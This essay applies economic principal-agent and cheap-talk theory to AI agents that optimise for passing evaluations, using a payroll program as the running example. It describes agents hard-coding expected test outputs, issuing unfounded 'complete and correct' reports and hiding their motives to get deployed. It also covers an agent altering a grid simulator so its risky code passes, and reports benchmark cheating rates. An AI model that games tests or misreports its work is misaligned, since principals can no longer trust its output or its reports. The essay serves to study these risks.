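# When an AI agent optimises for passing evaluations: proxy goals, cheap talk and the trustworthiness of its reports

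## The principal, the evaluation and two kinds of agent

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, whose actions may not serve the principal's interests. Economists have studied it since the 1970s, usually with employers and employees in mind. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites two early treatments, Jensen and Meckling's 1976 analysis and Kerr's 1975 paper "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B".

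The same problem appears when the agent is an AI system. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the standard case, in which the objective that developers write down for a system is a poor or incomplete version of what they want from it. This gap matters more now that AI agents write software and carry out other long tasks with little supervision. A principal who wants good work from such an agent can train and choose it only by evaluations, so she may end up with an agent that aims only to pass them. She will also depend on that agent to tell her how the work went.

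### A payroll program

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent for a program that calculates her company's monthly payroll. She cannot check the code herself, so she relies on a test suite and a reviewer. The test suite runs the program on data for some sample employees and compares each result with an expected figure. The reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model, reads the code and approves or rejects it. The agent hands in the program with a short message saying that it is complete and correct.

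The manager is the principal and the AI system is the agent. Her true goal is everything she wants from the program, whether or not anyone measures it: bank details that stay private, code the next programmer can follow, and the right pay for every employee, including the one who leaves on the 12th of the month. The share of tests passed and the reviewer's rating are proxies, measurable stand-ins for that goal. The test suite and the reviewer are graders. An evaluation is any procedure that scores or approves the agent's work, in training, before release or in daily use. A report is what the agent says about its work, its conduct or its aims; here it is the short message. The developer who trained the agent was once in the manager's position and had the same difficulty.

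In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a simple model of the relation between goal and proxy. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, but the objective she gives the agent includes only J of them, where J < L. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective. Community well-being is left out because it is extremely hard to measure. In the payroll case, the tests might cover ordinary salaries and overtime but not privacy or mid-month departures.

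The manager's two graders are realistic. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, coding evaluations typically use tests to check correctness and a language model to grade overall quality against written criteria.

### How training selects for the score

Developers also use much the same graders to train agents by reinforcement learning. The model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one such procedure in detail.

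The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. A verifier then scores each one. For code, it runs the answer against a set of test cases, and the team tried two rules: a reward equal to the share of tests passed, and a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, another language model reads the answer and gives it a score between 0 and 1, with no reference answer to compare it with. The procedure then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which is its score minus the average of its group:

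A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the score of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. Training makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the payroll program, the suite has ten tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. One attempt is a sound program and passes all ten. Another is a fake that also passes all ten, because it recognises the sample employees and prints the expected figures. The other two are honest but unfinished, and pass four tests each. The average score is 0.7, so the sound program and the fake each get an advantage of +0.3, and the unfinished programs each get −0.3. Training therefore pushes the model towards the fake as hard as towards the sound program, and away from the honest but unfinished work. If all four attempts had passed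 every test, their advantages would all have been zero, and the Olmo procedure would have discarded the group as uninformative, however many were fakes.

Selection acts on the score, so the true goal influences training only to the extent that the score reflects it. The tests behind the score can also be faulty. For part of its coding data, the Olmo team generated both solutions and test cases automatically, kept the problems whose solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and threw out any tests the solution failed. This filter is sensible, but it would miss a mistake shared by the solution and the test.

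Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris generalise the point in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025. They argue that training strengthens whatever patterns of computation inside the model produce the selected behaviour. For example, they consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests would get less reward than one that also passes the erroneous tests and raises its score from the reward model. When the reward has such flaws, training exerts some pressure against the motivation that the developer intended.

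The strength of this pressure is less clear. The essay points out that many current models probably finish training without the cheats that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them, and that much of their behaviour still comes from the earlier phase in which they learned to imitate text. Developers also test a model before releasing it and change the training if they dislike the results. This adds another round of selection, still based on evaluation, which helps when the new tests catch something the reward missed.

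### Where the two agents agree, and where they part

A good agent pursues the principal's true goal whether or not anyone measures it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such an agent formally in a game where a human and a robot act together. The human knows what she values, the robot at first does not, and the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward. Such an agent can be ignorant and make mistakes, but it has a reason to ask questions. An evaluation optimiser, by contrast, values only passing evaluations.

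The two kinds of agent can be impossible to tell apart. Let U(a) be the value of an action a to the principal, and S(a) the score it will receive. The good agent takes the action with the highest U, and the evaluation optimiser takes the one with the highest S. If the same action has the highest U and the highest S, equally capable agents of either kind will take it. For example, when the tests cover a payroll rule properly, both agents implement the rule, so a perfect record on such tasks is no evidence about which of them wrote the code.

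Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. This is a reason to doubt the claim by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the principal's private knowledge of what she wants. They argued that designers who could characterise the right reward function could program it in, but nobody programs a reward into today's agents in that sense.

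The agents differ in four ways. One is how they treat qualities that the evaluation leaves out. The good agent protects the bank details because the manager would want that, but the evaluation optimiser has no reason to spend effort on it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses a multi-task model of employment from economics to prove that, under five assumptions, any optimised agent puts too little effort into the qualities its evaluation does not cover.

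The gap between passing tests and satisfying a principal can be large. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for a benchmark that grades by automated tests. According to The Decoder's summary, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the software. The reviewers were strict, or at least inconsistent, since they approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore reports its scores relative to that baseline. An agent that was trying its best but lacked skill would also have changes rejected, so the study measures how far the tests differ from the maintainers' judgement but doesn't establish what the agent was aiming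 for.

The two kinds of agent also behave differently when the grader is wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests can be too strict when programmers wrote them to check one specific change rather than to accept any correct solution. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result. Suppose that one payroll test mistakenly requires overtime at the ordinary rate. A good agent that notices the mistake will pay overtime correctly, fail the test and tell the manager, whereas an evaluation optimiser will produce the wrong figure to pass. A footnote in the behavioural selection essay raises a case in between, in which repeated training on bad tests might leave an agent's aims intact but teach it the false belief that developers want hard-coded answers. That agent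 would stop hard-coding answers once the manager convinced it that this belief was wrong.

In March the manager uses the agent to correct old pay slips, with no tests and no reviewer, so nobody grades the work. The good agent works as before. The definition of the evaluation optimiser gives no clear prediction here, because no evaluation is under way. It might slack off. It might also behave as though a grader were watching, because acting on that assumption was always rewarded in training.

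The last place the two agents differ is the report. A good agent writes "complete and correct" to inform the manager, and would write something else if it knew of a fault. An evaluation optimiser treats the sentence as one more output that may affect approval. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything an agent did and said, from the outcome, the final state of the world. A booking agent can finish with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation, but someone can check the database. The manager has no similar way to check the parts of the payroll program that no test reaches.

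Economists call such a message cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. Cheap talk can still be informative if the sender has no reason to lie.

### What an evaluation optimiser might be after

"Values only passing evaluations" covers several aims. Mallen sorted them in *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He defines a fitness-seeker as an AI that wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to being selected, such as reward.

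In the classic case, the agent seeks reward on the episode, which is the set of actions that share one reward. Episode boundaries therefore affect the agent's incentives when it reports on its work. If the developer scores the payroll program and separately scores a later statement in which the agent lists its own faults, those are two episodes, and the agent has no reason to protect the earlier score when it writes the statement. A narrower variant cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted: G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … When a single undiscounted reward arrives at the end, as is common for language models, the two variants behave identically.

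Other fitness-seekers want to be deployed, and will give up reward to stay in use. Mallen distinguishes them from reward-seekers with a thought experiment in which a developer credibly offers the agent a high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated test. The reward-seeker accepts, although it knows that the developer will then try to train the tendency away. The deployment-seeker declines so that its motives stay hidden.

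A schemer wants to be deployed only because deployment brings power that serves some long-term goal. A "kludge" has no such overall aim and is a mixture of learned habits that together score well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests when writing code and flattering the user in conversation. Another candidate is Ryan Greenblatt's "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to make work look successful.

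The evaluation optimiser in the payroll example is closest to the agent that seeks reward on the episode. If the evaluation it cares about is the developer's decision to release it, it is closer to the deployment-seeker, which is harder to catch. All of these agents would pass the mistaken overtime test, so the manager cannot use it to tell which of them she has. This matters because motives that produce the same conduct in training can lead to radically different conduct in deployment, as Mallen argues in a later note, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*.

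So far, there are only arguments about which of the two training tends to produce. The case for fitness-seekers is that their aim is simple and works in every context, while a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning that training never exercises and may therefore erode. The case for schemers is that a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, though one reader of the December essay replied that counting goals proves little without knowing which ones neural networks are likely to learn. In a later note, Mallen concedes that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection on its aims, which might be the main influence on them.

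Mallen describes his types as idealised extremes that he does not expect to find in pure form. The pure evaluation optimiser is also an idealisation, as the behaviour of current systems shows. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents in ten categories of task, in most of which the agent was expected to work honestly but had a planted chance to cheat. In one, the agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but could open a file containing the coordinates. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Rates also varied between tasks for the same agent. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every episode of menial computation and in 90% of those in mathematical research, but never in the drawing competition or on the software tasks.

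A good agent would have scored zero throughout. A pure evaluation optimiser should have cheated wherever cheating helped and looked safe. Fear of detection does not easily explain why agents sometimes held back, because those that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less often. The uneven record looks more like Mallen's mixture of habits. However, as Phan and colleagues say, a low score shows only that an agent passed up the particular opportunities they had planned.

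The manager's agent is probably neither pure type. She needs to know how close it comes to the evaluation optimiser, how far its behaviour diverges from what she wants once the evaluation stops rewarding it, and how much she can learn from its claim that the program is complete and correct.

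## Theory: how optimising an evaluation draws effort away from the real goal

Employers had the payroll manager's problem long before AI agents existed. Kerr (1975) called it rewarding A while hoping for B. The manager rewards passed tests but hopes for correct pay, so an agent that responds to rewards will deliver passed tests.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that they sometimes need to reward one while hoping for the other. This defence seems to depend on a motive besides the reward, such as professional pride, to sustain effort towards the unrewarded goal. A pure evaluation optimiser, unlike a good agent, has no such motive.

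### Several tasks, some of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem mathematically. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam. Economists' standard model could not represent the opponents' worry, because its agent had only one task and the reward affected only how hard the agent worked. When an agent has several tasks, a reward also shifts attention from one to another.

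In their model the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the principal sees only a noisy measure of performance, x. She pays a wage w = αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the rate at which pay rises with measured performance. Suppose that basic skills are task 1, which the exam measures, and higher-order thinking is task 2, which nothing measures. If the teacher does some of both, the best value of α is a fraction with this numerator:

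B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other for the teacher, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on task 2 gets harder. The denominator is always positive and grows with the noise in the exam. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for exam results is smaller, and can even be negative. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the principal should reward exam results more strongly, since thinking skills benefit too.

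They also proved a more extreme result, with a building contractor as the example. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and without these the job is worth nothing to her. The contractor can move effort freely between the two. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time, which would leave the job worthless. Without a bonus, the contractor has no preference about how to divide the hours and will follow the homeowner's wishes.

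This proof assumes that people will do some work without extra pay, which may be true of contractors. But an agent that values only passing evaluations would have no reason to write the payroll program if the manager stopped scoring it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose remedies that carry over better. One is to group the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. Another is to restrict what the agent may do, as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to measure. The manager could have one agent write the calculations, which are tested, and keep the real bank details where that agent cannot reach them.

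Some evidence suggests that human firms behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry, where the best predictor that a company would employ its own sales staff instead of hiring independent representatives was that an individual's sales were hard to measure. They also describe a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who cheated in 1989 by passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating. Her cheating is closer to the payroll program that prints the expected figures than to a program whose author has merely neglected privacy.

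George Baker's 1992 paper on performance measurement found a similar distortion within a single job. In his model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the agent faces different situations that the principal cannot tell apart, and in some of them the measure is a poor guide to the value of effort. The agent puts too much effort into the wrong situations, and the principal does better with weaker incentives. A coding agent is in a similar position if it can recognise the sample employees in the test suite and the manager can't tell that it has.

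Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later described performance measures by two properties. Distortion is how far the actions that raise the measure differ from those that raise true value, and risk is the noise in the measure. The two need different remedies. A test suite that gives the same program the same score every time has almost no noise, but it can be badly distorted, and running it again will not reduce the distortion.

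### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for this problem, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the effect on the goal depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

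Suppose a developer generates many payroll programs and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores never stray far from real quality, the winner is probably a good program. But if a few programs score far above their worth, perhaps because they just print the expected figures, a large enough search will find one of them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption, common in earlier work, that the goal and the discrepancy between goal and score vary independently. It finds that dropping this assumption doesn't change the type of Goodhart effect when extreme values of both are rare. It also gives an example in which extreme discrepancies are more common and over-optimisation occurs.

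The multi-task models also lead to the law, but without assuming rare and extreme errors. Effort is limited, so the effort that a measure attracts is taken from other tasks. The contractor's bonus is an example of the strong version of the law, because the homeowner ends up worse off than if she had rewarded nothing. These models do not support the law as a universal rule, because a measure can be a target and still do good when the tasks support each other.

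### A model of an AI agent with limited effort

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang apply the multi-task model to AI. They divide the quality of a piece of work into N dimensions, q_1 to q_N. In the payroll program, one might be correct pay for ordinary salaries and another the privacy of bank details. The true value of the work to the principal is a weighted sum:

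W = w_1·q_1 + w_2·q_2 + … + w_N·q_N

Every weight w_i is positive. The evaluation covers only K of the N dimensions, where K < N, and gives each of those K a reward weight r_i. The agent has a fixed effort budget B, which for an AI system means computation. Effort on a dimension improves it, with diminishing returns.

The agent need not be a pure type. A number λ, between 0 and 1, gives the share of its motivation that comes from the evaluation. The rest comes from the principal's own goal. The agent therefore divides its effort as though each quality had an "effective weight":

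- λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − λ)·w_i if it does not

Wang and Huang claim only that the agent behaves as if it made this kind of calculation. They would estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without an evaluation. Their distortion index, D_i, is the effective weight of a quality divided by its true weight. The index is always 1 − λ for an unmeasured quality, which is lower than its value for any measured quality.

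An informal proof of their main result, that unmeasured qualities get too little effort, begins by dividing all the effective weights by 1 − λ. The agent's choice stays the same because only relative weights matter. Each unmeasured quality now has its true weight, and each measured quality has its true weight plus a bonus. The agent therefore behaves like a principal who overvalues whatever the tests measure.

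Effort is ideally divided so that the last unit spent on each quality is worth the same. The bonus raises what a unit of effort can earn on the measured qualities only. Because the budget is fixed, the agent moves effort away from an unmeasured quality until the last unit spent there is worth as much to the agent as a unit spent elsewhere. The principal loses value because the new division differs from the only ideal one.

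This proof assumes that every quality gets at least some effort in both the principal's ideal and the agent's choice. If privacy mattered so little to the manager that she would put no effort into it herself, she would lose nothing when an agent ignored it. Wang and Huang state that value always falls, without mentioning this exception.

Suppose the payroll program has two equally valuable qualities, so w_1 = w_2 = 1. Each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort is 1. The tests measure only the first quality, with reward weight 1, and 80% of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation. The effective weights are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 for the measured quality and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the other. The agent maximises √e_1 + 0.2√e_2, where e_1 and e_2 are its efforts on the two qualities. At the maximum, √e_2 is a fifth of √e_1, so e_2 is a twenty-fifth of e_1.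 The agent therefore spends about 0.96 of its effort on the measured quality and 0.04 on the other.

The table compares this agent with others whose motivation depends less or more on the evaluation. The first row describes a good agent and the last describes a pure evaluation optimiser.

| Share of motivation from the evaluation (λ) | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | True value |
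|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The manager sees only the column for measured quality, which improves from row to row while true value falls. If she tries all four agents and keeps the one with the best test results, she will choose the worst of them. An agent that gets half its motivation from the evaluation loses her only about 5% of the value, while one that gets 80% from it loses her about 17%.

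The same case shows that whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. Wang and Huang mistakenly say that a measured quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. Here the measured quality has an index of exactly 1 but gets almost twice the ideal effort. If its reward weight were 0.5, its index would be 0.6 and it would still get 0.9 of the effort, when the ideal is 0.5.

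They also describe wider tests and better-internalised goals as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. In this example they are substitutes, so success with either reduces the manager's need for the other. If she adds a test for the second quality, also with reward weight 1, she gains 0.24 in true value when λ is 0.8 and nothing when λ is 0, because a good agent was already looking after that quality.

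The model supports the strong version of Goodhart's law if optimising harder means that the evaluation supplies a larger share of the agent's motivation, because true value then falls. But if it means that the agent has more total effort and divides it in the same proportions, both qualities improve. The agent with λ = 0.8 would need about 44% more effort to match the good agent's true value of 1.41. A manager could therefore reasonably prefer a distorted agent to a good one that is much less capable.

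### Falling short and doing harm

Wang and Huang's model can support the claim that an agent optimising a proxy will fall short of the best possible outcome, but not the claim that it will leave the principal worse off than if she had never used the agent. In the model, qualities start at zero and effort can only raise them, so even an agent that optimises only for the evaluation produces something of value.

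Harm becomes possible when the agent can use up something the principal already has. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of this case, the world starts in some state and the agent changes it step by step to raise its proxy. Limited resources prevent the agent from raising every attribute at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

Their first theorem states that if the agent's changes settle to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest level. If some privacy were left, for instance, the agent could trade a little more of it for a gain on the proxy, so it would not have reached a final state. The lowest level might be tolerable, so this is not necessarily a disaster.

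The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. Take any level of utility, however low. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the principal below that level, provided that two conditions hold:

- Moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the principal.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

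The first condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more of other attributes. The theorem's converse also holds, so if the first condition fails, an agent can push some incomplete proxy to its limit without the principal's utility falling below every level and staying there.

A small example illustrates both conditions. Let s be the speed of the payroll system and p the privacy of its data, and suppose that s + p cannot exceed 0. The manager's utility is −e^(−s) − e^(−p), so each further improvement in either attribute helps her less and each further decline hurts her more. The system starts out slow and private, with s = −1 and p = 1, and her utility is −3.1. The agent's proxy includes only speed.

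At first the agent helps, raising her utility to −2, the best possible, at s = 0 and p = 0. But it keeps going, and at s = 1 and p = −1 her utility is back to −3.1. By s = 3 and p = −3 it is −20.1, and it continues to fall as long as there is privacy left to trade. If privacy could not drop below −1, perhaps because the agent has no access to the bank details, she would never end up worse off than she began.

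The paper's two remedies follow from this. One is to make the agent leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. This is difficult because the agent would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. This does not help if the agent wastes resources, since such an agent might destroy a great deal of privacy for a tiny gain in speed. The principal's safest course is then to switch it off immediately. An efficient agent gives up privacy only for the largest possible gain in speed. With such an agent, the principal can build the proxy from the attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they require. Small improvements in this proxy are sure to benefit her. She then looks at the new state of the world, chooses a new proxy and repeats the process. This works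 only if the agent changes things slowly enough for her to respond and does not interfere with her updates.

She can in theory reach the best possible state by combining the remedies. This all assumes that she can observe every attribute. The payroll manager can't see whether the program protects privacy, so she wouldn't know when to change the proxy unless someone told her.

### When a more capable agent is more dangerous

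In the payroll example above, the agent does more harm as it optimises its proxy further. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how capable an agent must be for this to end in catastrophe. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, such as the number of tests passed. Training a model to imitate human programmers uses a different kind of objective, which scores the model's actions directly.

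They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. One agent knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The best it can achieve is the "contemporary value". The other agent knows the world very well but pursues a goal unrelated to what the designer wants, so it can competently rearrange the world for no good purpose. The best result we can expect from it is the "primordial value". Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two values.

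Their example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of a huge blackout grows. The agent can cause this harm because it is competent, whereas an incompetent agent would have struggled to get any changes accepted.

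Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the designer's wishes that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results averaged to get V̄. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. It is large when safe results are very unlikely to arise by accident. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If p is small, most safe outcomes will be unattainable, so the proxy needs a long list of alternatives.

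Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more than any designer could supply. These figures do not come from the theorem, and the minimum it gives varies enormously with the values put into it. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for V̄ + σ̄/2 and a p of one in a million, the minimum is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. A designer could supply that much unless safe outcomes were vastly rarer, or individual outcomes much harder to attain, than these values assume.

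The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Under this assumption, an agent taught not to leak bank details would have learned nothing about whether to leak home addresses. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to attain. The argument is weaker if a model generalises well from one group to another.

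The paper also contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the designer can convey only a small amount of information, and some of the harmless, uninformed policies are better than others. Then some proxy within that limit, optimised with the right amount of pressure, leads the agent to do better than the contemporary value. The pressure has to be low enough to keep the agent close to its harmless starting point. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early.

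This proves that a safe and useful setting exists, but doesn't show how to find it or how useful it will be. Limiting an agent also reduces the good it can do. The result suggests that an agent too weak to find the trick of printing the expected figures might do more useful work on the payroll program than one that finds it.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, for example by producing code too complex for the reviewer to follow. More capability could then reduce the principal's welfare, even though it always helps in their main model. They have only a partial proof. This danger differs from the one in the electricity example, because the agent could confuse its reviewer without touching the tests or the simulator.

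### How far the assumptions hold

The results of Wang and Huang's model depend largely on the fixed budget, which is a fair description of an agent at any given moment. The model also assumes that the evaluation always rewards further improvement, but many tests have a pass mark. Suppose that in the two-quality example the agent gets no further credit once the measured quality reaches 0.8. The agent with λ = 0.8 will spend 0.64 of its effort to reach the mark and the remaining 0.36 on the other quality. True value is then 1.40, almost the ideal. A pure evaluation optimiser would stop at the pass mark and leave the rest of its effort unused. Its true value would be only 0.80, lower than without the pass mark.

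The model also assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for another. In practice, clear code may help the agent pass the tests and also help the next programmer. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, but say that some remains unless the links are perfect. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, however, a stronger reward for the measured task can benefit both tasks if work on it makes the unmeasured one easier.

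Their most contested claim is that evaluation coverage falls towards zero as an agent gets more tools. They argue that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that many pairs of tools add another, because the agent can combine them wrongly. If every pair counts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool then covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage approaches zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

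The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on a fixed fraction of all pairs of tools mattering. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage need not fall. The calculation also counts every quality equally, although a developer would check the important ones first.

End-to-end tests also pose a problem for the claim. If the payroll agent uses a database, a tax table and a calendar, comparing final pay with the correct figure checks all of them together. Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers only one dimension, however complex the grader behind it. This confuses the number of scores with what they measure. A single score that equalled the true value of the work would lead the agent to divide its effort ideally. Real scores differ from true value, and that difference, rather than the number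 of scores, distorts the agent's effort. Wang and Huang's argument that lower coverage leads to greater distortion also relies on a relationship that their main result does not establish. They propose a test: giving the same model more tools and measuring whether its work gets worse on qualities that nobody evaluates.

Economic models also have general limitations when applied to AI. Economists usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and is unsure only about what it has done. Much of the worry about AI concerns actions the principal has not thought of. A model can include such an action, but the bad result then follows almost directly from that assumption, so the model is little evidence of how likely the result is in practice. Few models have a principal who is less capable than the agent. Results also tend to depend on the details of the situation, so the size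 of the loss in one model is a poor guide to the loss in another.

Training also differs from a wage contract. A bonus leaves a worker's preferences the same, but training changes what an agent is disposed to do, and the change may persist after the reward has gone. Training on an evaluation may therefore alter λ, which Wang and Huang's model takes as given. An employer can also reduce some kinds of gaming by keeping workers unsure which task she will reward, but she has to know what the tasks are. For example, a manager who has not considered that an agent might recognise her sample employees will not think to change them.

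## Theory: what an unverified report can convey when interests differ

The payroll manager can judge the qualities that no test covers only from the agent's cheap talk. How much she can learn from it depends on how far the agent's interests differ from hers.

Cheap talk can achieve a lot when interests mostly coincide. Mark Dean's 2017 lecture notes give the example of villagers deciding whether to join a hunt. The hunt is worth 1 to each of them if everyone joins and nothing otherwise, and joining has a private cost between 0 and slightly more than 1. Without talk nobody hunts, because each villager fears that someone else will find it too costly, and this fear makes everyone still less willing to join. If they all announce "yes" or "no" beforehand and hunt only if every answer is "yes", villagers with costs below 1 say "yes", the others say "no", and nobody gains by lying.

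### A sender who wants a little more

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests only partly overlap. In the simplest version of their model, the state of the world is a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A sender sees ω and sends a costless message. A receiver, who can't see ω, reads the message and chooses an action a, also between 0 and 1. Their losses are:

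- receiver: (a − ω)²
- sender: (a − ω − b)²

The receiver wants the action a to equal the state ω, and the sender wants it to be higher by b, the bias. In the payroll case, ω could measure how reliable the program is, and a could be the share of staff whose pay the manager moves to it. If ω is 0.50 and b is 0.12, the manager wants to move 50% of the staff and the agent wants 62%.

The agent can't credibly report exact values in this setting. If the manager believed the agent's number, an agent with a program worth 0.50 would report 0.62 and get exactly what it wanted. If she learned to subtract 0.12, it would report 0.74. A different code wouldn't help, because as long as each message reveals one exact state, the agent can send the message that belongs to a slightly better program.

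Vaguer reports can still convey information. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only which interval contains the state. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it in a corrigendum, so the theorem still holds.

To find the intervals, call their boundaries t_0 = 0, t_1, and so on up to t_N = 1. A receiver who knows only that ω lies in interval j does best to choose its midpoint, a_j. Now take a sender whose state falls exactly on the boundary t_j. It must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the one above, or senders just to one side of the boundary would want to switch. The action it would like best, t_j + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

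t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1}) / 2

Replacing each action with the midpoint of its interval and rearranging gives:

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length ℓ, the lengths of all N add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). The largest possible number of intervals is therefore:

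N(b) = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against this derivation and finds that they reveal far more than it allows.

With b = 0.12, N(N − 1) must be below 4.17, so there can be at most two intervals. The first has length 0.26 and the second 0.74. The manager moves 0.13 of the staff if the report is "poor" and 0.63 if it is "good". An agent whose program is worth 0.20 would like 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it reports "poor". An agent whose program is worth 0.30 would like 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it reports "good". At the boundary of 0.26, the agent would like 0.38, which is 0.25 from each.

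A report of "poor" is much more precise than a report of "good", because it narrows the state to about a quarter of the scale, while "good" leaves almost three quarters of the scale possible.

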